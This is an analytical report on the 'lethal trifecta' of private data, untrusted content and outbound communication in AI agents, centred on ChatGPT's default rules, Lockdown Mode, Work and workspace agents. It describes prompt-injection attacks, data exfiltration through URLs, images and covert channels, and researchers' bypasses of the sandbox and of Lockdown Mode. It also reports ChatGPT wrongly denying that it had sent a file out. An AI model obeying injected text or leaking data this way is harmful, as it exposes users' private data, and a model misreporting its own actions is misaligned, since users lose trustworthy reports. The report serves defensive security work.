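# The lethal trifecta in AI agent products: what vendors block by fixed rule and what they leave to the customer

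## The three conditions for data theft, and what it means to remove one by rule

An outsider can steal data through an AI agent that can read private data, takes in text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. Simon Willison, an open-source software developer who writes about the security of language models, named this combination the lethal trifecta in June 2025. The Economist and security engineers at Meta took up the idea within months. Part of its appeal is that people can judge the risk by what the model can reach, which is easier than predicting how it will behave under attack.

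If any one of the three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails. Products differ in whether they remove a capability or only discourage its misuse.

### Agents, tools and injected instructions

In this report, an agent is a large language model that can use tools. A tool is a function that other software provides to the model, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the task is complete.

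OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security officers, uses invoice processing to compare agents with conventional software and human employees. Conventional software pays invoices that match its rules and stops at anything else. An employee who notices a lapsing subscription sees that renewing it would be a new commitment, and asks someone. An agent may infer that the renewal would help it process the invoices, and try to pay. The flexibility that makes the agent useful can thus lead it to exceed its task even without an attack, and an attacker can exploit the same flexibility on purpose.

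The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the model reads the CV as part of its normal work.

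David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people about how to fix it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which an attacker gets a privileged program to use its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

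Developers label the text a model receives to show which part came from the user, which part a tool returned and which part is the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. Yet when they applied it to a real conversation, it responded to style. Passages that sounded like a model's reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability when correctly labelled, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% when falsely labelled as the user's words. Style, which an attacker can control, therefore outweighed the provider's labels in these tests.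 Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source to 70% where it found the most.

### Why theft needs all three legs

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the three legs an attacker needs, in addition to this weakness, to steal data. The private-data leg is access to something worth stealing. The untrusted-content leg is any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model. The outbound leg is any means of external communication that could carry the data away, a step security engineers call exfiltration.

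Data theft requires all three conditions. An agent that reads hostile web pages and can contact any site may fall entirely under an attacker's control, but if it has no private data, there is nothing to steal. An agent that reads only text from trusted people may make mistakes with a company's files, but no attacker is directing it. An agent that reads both private data and hostile text might follow every injected instruction and collect the data an attacker wants, but it can't deliver that data without a way to send it out.

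The three conditions apply to the agent as a whole, so checking its tools one by one can miss the danger. One tool may read a private calendar, another may search the web and a third may post messages, and none of them looks dangerous alone. A single tool can also meet more than one condition. An email account, for example, holds private data and can receive text from anyone.

The ability to send data out is the least obvious of the three conditions, because many actions that send data don't look like sending. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the most common case. When an agent opens a web page, it gives the site the page's full address, which websites routinely log. If an attacker can get the agent to add private information to an address on the attacker's site and open it, the information ends up in the attacker's log. Loading an image has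 the same effect and can happen in the background. A link that the agent only displays also leaks the information if the user clicks it.

Even so, Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, called the outbound leg the easiest to remove. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, gave a fuller reason in a June 2026 comment on Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests. He wrote that this is the leg a vendor can restrict with the least loss of usefulness. People connect an agent to their files so it can read them, and send it to the web so it can read what strangers have published. Few need it to contact arbitrary servers. The record supports this, since vendors promptly fixed almost all of the many data leaks Willison had collected by mid-2025, usually by closing the way out. However, this leg is easiest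 to remove only in the sense that the product loses the least usefulness. Finding every way out is still difficult, and Willison warned in the talk that they take many forms.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

A vendor can restrict any of the three conditions with a deterministic or a probabilistic control. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. For example, the harness can block every address that is not on an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses, even when injected instructions have misled the model. A probabilistic control depends on a model's judgement. Vendors can train the model to resist injected instructions, or add a classifier, a second model that inspects text or proposed actions and blocks those that look like an attack. Probabilistic controls work some of the time, perhaps nearly all of the time.

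Willison's view is that nearly all is not enough, because 99% is "a failing grade" in application security. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injection attempts and an attacker makes 100 of them, each independent of the others. The chance that the filter stops every one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one gets through is the remainder:

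1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance exceeds 50% after 69 attempts. With a filter that stops 99.9%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% over 1,000. Attempts take little effort, since one is often just an email or a paragraph on a web page.

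Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can overstate or understate the risk. A filter that blocks one message will probably block a hundred copies of it. Failed attempts also leave traces, and David C advises organisations to log and investigate them, which might cut a run of attempts short. But a serious attacker varies the message and learns from each refusal. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts, describes how Milad Nasr and 13 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original reports, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A group of 500 human attackers competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

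There is a reasonable case for layering several imperfect safeguards instead of removing a condition. The Economist suggested in September 2025 that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who could not trust their iron and so used more of it than the load required. Willison (2025) accepted much of this but thought it wrong for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. Poor iron, by contrast, fails regardless of where failure would do the most harm. Layers still help, especially when their weaknesses differ, but there is less reason to expect different weaknesses if each layer is another language model reading the same text. Not everyone in the industry agrees that a condition must be removed. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested in August 2026 that a reviewing model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, amounted to "defeating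 the lethal trifecta".

Official advice has leaned towards rules. David C recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do, and less into keeping malicious text away from the model. OpenAI gives similar advice, using the example of a coding agent that finds text in a repository telling it to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. "Instructions alone are a weak defense", the company writes, and it wants policies on the repository to block the change, though the agent may still attempt it.

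A deterministic control gives the same answer every time, so a badly worded rule will repeat the same mistake. OpenAI points to a common failure in lists of trusted websites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to another address, and a rule that checks only the first address will approve the request regardless of where the redirect leads.

### How a rule can narrow a leg without cutting it

Even a rule with no such gap may let some data out. If an agent can open only the addresses on a fixed list, and can't alter them, it can't write a password into an address. But its choice of which address to open can still reveal information to anyone who sees the requests arrive.

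The size of that signal has an upper limit. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among N addresses distinguishes N possibilities, so a single request carries at most log2 N bits, a formula that Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, apply to agents that browse the web. With two addresses the limit is 1 bit. With 1,000 it is just under 10. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, N is 36, one address for each letter of the alphabet and each digit:

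log2 36 ≈ 5.2 bits per request

Under a rule OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT, the agent may automatically open an address only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. This is much stronger than a list of respectable sites, because an address that already existed is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. The agent can still choose among existing addresses, and Embrace The Red's post on the rule concludes that small amounts of information can still leak.

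The rule almost entirely prevents the theft of whole files but leaves short secrets exposed. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, which four requests at 5.2 bits each could carry. A one-megabyte document contains 8 million bits and would need around 1.5 million requests. The 5.2 bits per request is a ceiling, since requests can arrive out of order or go missing. A vendor can reduce the leak further by limiting the number of requests, or by forbidding the agent to open the same address twice in a session, as the post suggests. The attack also fails if the attacker can see none of the requests.

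Data can also leak through permitted messages. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that a list of allowed destinations does not limit what the messages sent there contain. An ordinary-looking message can hide data in invisible characters, in its spacing, or in when it is sent.

A leg is therefore open if no rule limits it, narrowed if a rule closes some routes and leaves others, as with the list of addresses, and cut if a rule removes it. Cutting the outbound leg means that nothing the model can influence may reach a place where an outsider can observe it, which is a demanding standard.

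### Two rules that allow any two of three

The idea of allowing two dangerous properties but refusing the third is older than AI agents. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has had such a rule in its *Chromium Docs* since 2019, according to Willison (2025). Under *The Rule Of 2*, code may have no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege (wide power over the user's computer). The rule is meant to prevent memory corruption, a type of bug that lets malformed input take control of a program. Chrome's security team will generally refuse a new feature that combines all three. To comply, developers can rewrite the code in a safer language, verify cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted source, or run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few powers.

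Like the trifecta, Chromium's rule names three conditions that are dangerous together and calls for removing at least one. But it doesn't cover data leaving the machine, and one of its remedies, rewriting the code in a safer language, has no counterpart in agents, because nobody can rewrite a language model in a language that keeps instructions and data apart.

Meta drew on both ideas. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

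- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something in another system, such as by deleting a file or making a booking. An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own, and Meta asks for at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

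Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could run in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes [B]. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which Meta counts as removing [C]. But the assistant can still send email, so this last option restricts [C] without removing it, and the protection depends on who is on the recipient list or how carefully the person checks the draft. Meta itself mentions that a user might confirm a warning without reading it. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent may browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication has been permanently disabled.

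The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta added changes of state to the third property, which brings in harms that don't require sending data anywhere, such as an injected instruction to wipe a database. Willison welcomed the addition but criticized Meta's diagram for marking every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state. That pair can do damage even if the agent has no access to private data. For example, if an agent reads public comments and can edit a public web page, a hostile comment might get it to deface the page.

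Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can still change things freely, but only things that do not matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply repairs the logic, since the public web page now counts as a sensitive system and the agent that edits it has all three properties. But somebody now has to decide whether each system the agent can touch is "sensitive". Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security foundation OWASP, was more sceptical of both schemes. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he called them "helpful heuristics" and said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. That is a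 fair objection for damage in general, but the original argument still holds for theft by an outsider, provided that one of its three conditions is really absent.

### Four questions for an agent product

A customer can check, for each of the three conditions, whether the product removes it, restricts it or leaves it open, and whether a fixed rule or a model's judgement produces that result. For example, a product might block most outbound requests by rule and have a classifier screen the rest. The rule then restricts the agent's ability to send data out, and protection against the remaining requests depends on the classifier's success rate.

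A strict rule that is off by default protects only the customers who find it in the settings menu and accept losing the features it disables.

The rule may be set by the vendor that supplies the product, an administrator at the organisation deploying it, a builder who assembles an agent on the vendor's platform, or the individual user. For agents that run on a provider's platform, OpenAI assigns the provider much of the responsibility for securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The customer decides which data the agent may access, what authority it has and when a person must approve an action. Users are the least well placed to make such decisions. In the August 2025 talk, Willison objected to products that invite users to mix tools from different suppliers, because users who may never have heard of the three conditions must then keep them apart.

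## ChatGPT chat and its optional Lockdown Mode

With its default settings, ChatGPT can meet all three conditions in a single conversation. It can draw on private data from uploaded files, its memory of earlier chats and connected services such as Gmail. It reads web pages and documents that strangers may have written. It can also send information out by opening a web address, loading an image or acting through a connected service. OpenAI applies fixed rules to all users that restrict how information can leave. Since 2026 it has also offered Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with much tighter restrictions, though hostile text can still reach the model with either protection in place.

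### What the default settings block

ChatGPT can write programs and run them in a container, a sandbox on OpenAI's servers. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that programs in the container could not make requests to the internet. They could install software packages, but only through a proxy, an intermediary server that OpenAI runs, so package requests went to OpenAI rather than to an address the program chose.

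A separate tool downloads files from the web into the container. When Willison tried to get ChatGPT to add data to a web address and download from it, the tool blocked the download because ChatGPT had not yet viewed that address in the conversation. To view it, ChatGPT would have to use the browsing tool, which has its own filter. That filter allowed a short made-up addition to an address but blocked a longer one containing Willison's earlier prompts. He thought this setup was probably safe, but wondered whether an experienced security researcher could get around it.

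Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container's block on outbound requests had missed one channel, through which a conversation's contents could leave without warning to the user. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The model's judgement didn't provide a backup safeguard, because the model operated as if the container couldn't send anything out. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent their test file anywhere, it answered no.

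For links and images, the main safeguard is the known-address rule described earlier, which lets ChatGPT automatically open only addresses already found on the public web. For any other address, OpenAI either has the agent try a different website or warns the user, who can still open the link, that it may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI chose this rule over a list of trusted sites partly because a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, and people would learn to click through them. Users could learn to click through this rule's warnings too, though there should be fewer of them.

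OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the safeguard Safe Url. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the trained model refuses, and that Safe Url handles the rest. Safe Url is meant to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. The safeguard also covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and deep research, a feature that searches and reads many sources to answer one question.

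OpenAI needs the backstop because, by its own account, filters that screen incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks. It compares the filters' task to detecting a lie without the necessary context. Its example of such an attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was written as an ordinary work email about a restructuring. The attack succeeded in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's email.

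Willison's short made-up address loaded without a warning, which should not have happened on a strict reading of the rule. Perhaps the check allowed short additions at the time, or did not yet apply fully to that tool.

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, reported the image-loading leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023. Rehberger found ways around it and places where OpenAI had not applied it, including the Mac and iPhone apps. Stronger checks followed around August 2025.

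OpenAI describes the current rule in a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Rehberger, the paper acknowledges that an agent can still leak up to log2 N bits per request by choosing among N existing addresses. He nonetheless considers the rule a significant improvement. He also worries that an OpenAI developer building a new feature may not know about the safeguard and so may not use it.

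Other ways for data to leave ChatGPT depend on the user's approval. GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT often built by strangers, can call outside services. When one does, a dialog shows the user what data will be sent and where. Canvas, a workspace in which ChatGPT writes documents and small web applications, runs its code in a sandbox and asks the user before that code contacts the network. By default, therefore, OpenAI restricts outbound communication with rules that apply to everyone, but leaves many of the exceptions to the user.

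### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the mode "deterministically disables" tools that an attacker could use to take data out of a conversation or a connected service. The help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions as of early December 2026. The list includes agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites for the user.

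| Feature | Under Lockdown Mode | Outbound route that this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached (stored) copies of pages | Live requests, whose addresses the website can log |
| Images | ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | The request that an image's host receives when the image loads |
| Deep research | Off | The searches and page visits of a long research task |
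| Agent mode | Off | Anything the agent could type or submit on a live website |
| Canvas networking | Users cannot approve network access for Canvas code | Requests from that code to outside servers |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis | The request to the server that holds the file |

The restriction on browsing gives the most protection. OpenAI says that no live requests leave its controlled network when ChatGPT reads cached pages. This also addresses the weakness OpenAI acknowledges in its paper, because the site owner receives no requests. But relying on cached pages means search results may be out of date, incomplete or missing.

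Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode completely. OpenAI says it disables a feature when it can't offer "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for it. The mode also prevents users from approving Canvas requests for network access, which they might normally do without much thought.

In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload documents and images for ChatGPT to analyse, and they can generate images. The mode does not change memory, conversation sharing, or the settings for whether OpenAI may train models on conversations. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

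Lockdown Mode still lets untrusted content reach the model. OpenAI says that injected instructions can still arrive through a cached web page or an uploaded file, and can change the model's behaviour or make its answer wrong. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to compare three suppliers' proposals, and one supplier has hidden an instruction in its document to rank it first. Lockdown Mode would not prevent the false ranking, because the attack works without sending any data out of the conversation.

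OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode will stop every data theft. It says that data could still leave through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features, or techniques that nobody has found yet.

Within months, Check Point had found a way around the mode, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November. The flaw was in HTML previews, which display a working web page inside the conversation. A sandbox was supposed to stop previews from contacting outside servers without the user's consent, but its permissions did not properly contain pop-up windows. A window could open outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions no longer applied, and in the desktop app this could happen without a click. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. TechRadar's *AI security controls are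 only as strong as the wider application environment* adds that OpenAI made the fix on its own servers.

Willison writes in *59 posts tagged "sandboxing"* that HTML previews appear to be the latest version of Canvas. He also describes a separate flaw in the feature that could expose the account of a signed-in user who opened a shared conversation. The security company Parameter Labs disclosed the flaw in October 2026. OpenAI fixed this one too and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought low for such a serious flaw.

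The Lockdown Mode flaw resembles the problem Rehberger had worried about. One feature had a way out that the restrictions did not cover, so no attacker had to persuade a model that the restrictions were wrong. A fixed rule offers no protection on a route its designers missed.

### Who turns it on, and who can turn it off

Lockdown Mode is off by default. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare or ChatGPT for Teachers. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-serve Business accounts, which small companies can set up without OpenAI's sales staff.

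On personal and self-serve Business accounts, users turn the mode on in their security settings. They can also turn it off for a single chat, from a label beside the message box or from the chat's menu, which is convenient when they need one live search. But the mode doesn't alter memory, so an unprotected chat may still be able to use memory from protected ones. Users also have to recognise which chats are safe to exempt, and ChatGPT is likely to read text written by strangers in any chat that needs the live web.

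In a managed workspace, where an organisation's administrators control the accounts, an administrator creates a role, marks it as a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. The role's restrictions apply even if a person has another role that permits the blocked feature. To restore access, a workspace owner has to remove the person or group from the Lockdown Mode role.

### Apps under Lockdown Mode

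Apps, OpenAI's name for connectors, can supply private data and can also carry it out. The mode treats them differently depending on the account.

OpenAI decides what Lockdown Mode blocks on personal and self-serve Business accounts. When the mode reached these accounts in June 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that it blocked live access to connectors and all their write actions. Connectors that used synced data, a copy already stored with OpenAI, still worked. By December, OpenAI's wording was less definite. The mode now blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", and the help page doesn't list which actions conflict. It does list ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents as unavailable.

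In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app because, OpenAI says, some critical work depends on apps. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available to people in the mode. If an administrator leaves an app's write actions on, an employee in Lockdown Mode may have an outbound route that a locked-down personal account lacks.

OpenAI advises administrators to sort apps and actions into two levels of risk:

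- **High risk, not recommended:** any read or write action in an untrusted app, and write actions in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result.
- **Medium risk, to use with caution:** read actions in a trusted app, write actions whose results only trusted people can see, and sources that an administrator has had indexed in advance.

Even reading from an untrusted app counts as high risk, because ChatGPT has to send the app a query. An injected instruction could put private data in that query, and whoever runs the app would receive it. The query is less of a concern with a trusted app, though the app can still supply data that an attacker wants to send out by another route.

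The risk of a write action depends on who can see the result. For example, a comment on an internal ticket that only colleagues can read would be medium risk, while the same comment on a public project page would be high risk. OpenAI tells administrators to avoid a write action unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see its result. That may be hard to confirm for a shared calendar or a document with outside collaborators, since employees can change who has access after the administrator approves the action.

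ChatGPT can search a stored copy of an indexed source without contacting the live service. In June, Help Net Security described synced connectors as lower risk for this reason. Synced connectors may now be of little use, because OpenAI says in its guide for administrators that it has ended administrator-managed sync.

### Administrators' control over private data

That guide, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, describes controls that apply whether or not an organisation uses Lockdown Mode. They mainly restrict access to private data, one part of the trifecta, by limiting which services and content ChatGPT can reach.

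Default app settings in ChatGPT depend on the customer's plan. In Business, apps are on by default, and an administrator has to turn off the unwanted ones. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps on, and apps that OpenAI adds later are generally off until an administrator enables them. Google Drive's newer actions for documents, spreadsheets and slides are likewise on by default in Business and off in Enterprise and Edu. Smaller companies, which are less likely to have security staff, therefore start with the more open settings.

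Enterprise and Edu administrators can also limit an app to particular roles so that, for instance, only the finance team can connect the accounting system. Business administrators can only turn an app on or off for the whole workspace.

In many apps, administrators can enable read and write actions separately. They can also choose in advance whether to allow all actions an app adds later, only the read actions, or none. Choosing none does not disable actions already in use.

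A separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks the user before using an app. It can ask every time, ask only before making changes, or skip asking for actions it considers low-risk. An administrator may also be able to let a particular app act without any prompts, though OpenAI does not offer this option in the standard workspace-wide setting and says it carries elevated risk. These permissions apply to ordinary conversations, while the people who build workspace agents set those agents' permissions separately.

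For some apps, administrators can exclude part of the content. A sensitivity label, in Microsoft's products, is a tag such as "confidential" that an organisation attaches to its files and messages. The available exclusions differ by app:

- **Google Drive:** administrators can allow or block whole shared drives, and decide separately about employees' personal drives. They cannot exclude a single folder or file.
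- **SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service:** they can allow or block site collections and exclude content with chosen sensitivity labels.
- **Microsoft Teams:** they can allow or block teams, and exclude teams with chosen labels. Rules about teams do not block ordinary one-to-one, group or meeting chats.
- **Outlook email:** they can exclude messages with chosen labels, but ChatGPT does not separately check labels inside attached files.

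The controls for Google Drive, Teams and Outlook are available only in Enterprise workspaces where OpenAI has enabled them. All of these controls apply in addition to the connected service's own permissions, so ChatGPT cannot open a file that the employee isn't allowed to see.

Some of these settings are easy to get wrong because an empty list doesn't always have the same effect. An empty list of allowed drives in Google Drive blocks every shared drive, but clearing the lists of teams in Microsoft Teams removes those restrictions. If the list of email domains that employees may use to connect an app is empty, they can connect accounts from any domain. OpenAI advises administrators to test a permitted item and a restricted one after each change.

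An employee can also bypass a workspace's rules by connecting a work account to a personal ChatGPT account. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block new connections of this kind for about 30 apps, including Gmail, Slack and SharePoint. Verifying a company's domain does not turn on the block, and the block does not remove existing connections.

OpenAI does not verify custom apps, which organisations add themselves, and it tells customers to add only those they know and trust.

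### Whether the default is enough

OpenAI introduced Elevated Risk labels together with Lockdown Mode. The labels mark some features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer can grant internet access, with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate. Users decide whether to use a labeled feature, since the label does not restrict it. OpenAI plans to remove each label when it judges that better safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use.

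When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June 2026, Willison praised its use of deterministic restrictions. He also inferred that if people need the mode for strong protection against data theft, ChatGPT's default settings do not provide "robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks".

He later added a statement from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said that the mode "is not meant for everyone". Stuckey recommended it for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and said that the loss of features is worthwhile for them. OpenAI had similarly said in February that most users did not need the mode, and had given executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of people it was meant for.

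Stuckey's statement is compatible with Willison's inference, because it is about who should give up features for more protection, not how well the default settings would withstand a determined attacker. OpenAI's policy supports Willison on that second question. If OpenAI disables deep research and agent mode in Lockdown Mode because it can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them, then people who use those features under the default settings don't have such guarantees either.

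Stuckey's advice is still reasonable as a judgement about risk. A determined attacker is more likely to target a bank executive than someone planning a holiday, and the known-address rule already blocks the simplest thefts for both. But an instruction injected into a public web page can reach anyone whose agent reads it, even if the attacker doesn't know who they are. For ordinary users, the data they handle, Stuckey's third criterion, is therefore the better guide. A bookkeeper who connects a drive full of payroll records has good reason to turn on Lockdown Mode, even at an obscure firm.

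## ChatGPT Work, workspace agents and Codex

OpenAI's other agent products have different default limits on sending data out. The cloud version of ChatGPT Work, which carries out long tasks for a single user, appears to let its programs contact any website by default. Workspace agents, which employees build and share with colleagues, need a person's approval for write actions unless the builder removes that step. Codex, the coding agent, runs commands without internet access until someone enables that access.

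### What Willison found in ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) explains that the name covers two products. Work Local runs in the desktop app and can use files and programs on the user's computer. Work Cloud runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts. Willison's tests in August 2026 covered only Work Cloud.

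The biggest difference from ordinary ChatGPT is network access in the container where the agent runs code. In Chat, a proxy stops programs from reaching websites, and Willison could no longer get Chat to install software packages by August either. In Work Cloud, programs could reach the internet. Willison found a setting that limits them to a list of allowed domains, but "the default appears to be open to all". If so, a program the agent writes can send data to any server.

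Willison inferred this default from using the product, and OpenAI neither confirms nor contradicts it in its help pages on the cloud browser, Enterprise settings and Lockdown Mode. OpenAI was also changing Work quickly at the time, so the default may be different now.

Work Cloud also has a full Chrome browser, which can fill in forms and run scripts on the pages it loads. Its default is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks the user before it visits a new website. The user can switch to "Auto approve", under which ChatGPT reviews each address instead of the user and asks only about those that seem unsafe, or to "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting.

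ChatGPT is also meant to ask for confirmation before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that would be hard to reverse. Opening a web page would rarely look like such an action, even though the page's address can carry data out. OpenAI describes the website prompt as a control on the cloud browser, so the prompt probably would not apply to a request that a program in the container makes directly.

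Work Cloud also gives the agent access to more private data. Each Chat conversation starts with no files, whereas Willison found that Work sessions share storage. He had 171 folders from past sessions, and a change made in one running session appeared immediately in the others. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, found that the agent did not open another task's folder on its own but would do so when told to. This is weak protection, because an injected instruction could tell it to open one. Shlok also described a tool that searches the user's earlier Chat and Work conversations and returns relevant excerpts.

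Sign-ins also carry over between tasks. After Shlok signed in to Google in one task, a new task was already signed in. The password never reaches the model, because the user types it into a form that sends it straight to the browser. But an attacker who has taken control of the agent doesn't need the password while the session is open. Users can end a session by clearing that site's cookies in the cloud browser settings.

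Work can also build and publish websites. By default, only its creator can see a new site, so publishing does not leak anything. Once someone makes the site public, strangers can read whatever the agent puts there.

### Who can restrict Work in an organisation

OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes separate switches for Work Cloud and Work Local, which workspace owners and administrators can set for the default role and for each custom role. The page describes no domain list for Work's programs, so an administrator can turn Work Cloud on or off for a role but has no documented way to limit it to a few named sites.

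Administrators also decide whether events in a connected app can start a task. OpenAI leaves this off by default in Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces. Turning it on makes exposure to untrusted content harder to supervise, since a stranger's action could start a task when nobody is watching.

OpenAI recommends in its quickstart guide for Enterprise administrators that they review Work Cloud access for every role before inviting staff. It advises particular care in workspaces where permissions from several roles add up, because a person may keep access through a role the administrator forgot.

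One customer, California State University, Chico, restricts both access to Work and the data used with it. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a support page from September 2026, tells staff and students to request Work before they can use it, though the university approves most requests automatically. The page also forbids using Work with Level 1 or Level 2 data, the university's more sensitive categories. The access switch is a fixed rule, but the data ban depends on people remembering it when they attach a file or connect an account.

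It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode covers Work. OpenAI lists "Agent mode" among the features that Lockdown Mode disables, and Work is an agent. But the help page doesn't mention Work, and it says the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. Work runs on the same harness as Codex, according to Shlok, and draws on the same usage allowance. Lockdown Mode might therefore turn Work off or leave it connected. Until OpenAI clarifies this, an administrator who puts people in a Lockdown Mode role should also turn off Work Cloud for them.

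Shlok reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman has confirmed that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026. If the merged product keeps Work's open network default, the many people who now use only Chat would lose one of its stronger fixed rules.

### Workspace agents and their three sets of permissions

An employee sets up a workspace agent once for a recurring job, then shares it with colleagues, who can run it in ChatGPT or Slack. It can also run on a schedule or when another system calls it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* suggests using one to process vendor requests or respond to inbound sales leads. Both jobs involve reading text from outside the company, so exposure to untrusted content, one of the three elements of the trifecta, is often part of the agent's purpose.

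Workspace agents were off by default for Enterprise workspaces at launch. Once an administrator enables them, three parties determine what an agent can do, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

| Who decides | What they control |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Which apps agents can use, and which read and write actions; limits on the details of an action across the whole workspace; who may build, publish or run agents |
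| Builder | Which of the available tools the agent has; whose account it uses; when it asks for approval; limits on the details of an action for that agent |
| Source system, such as Google Drive | What the connected account may open or change |

As in ordinary ChatGPT, the source system's permissions set the outer boundary of the private-data leg, whatever the administrator and builder have allowed.

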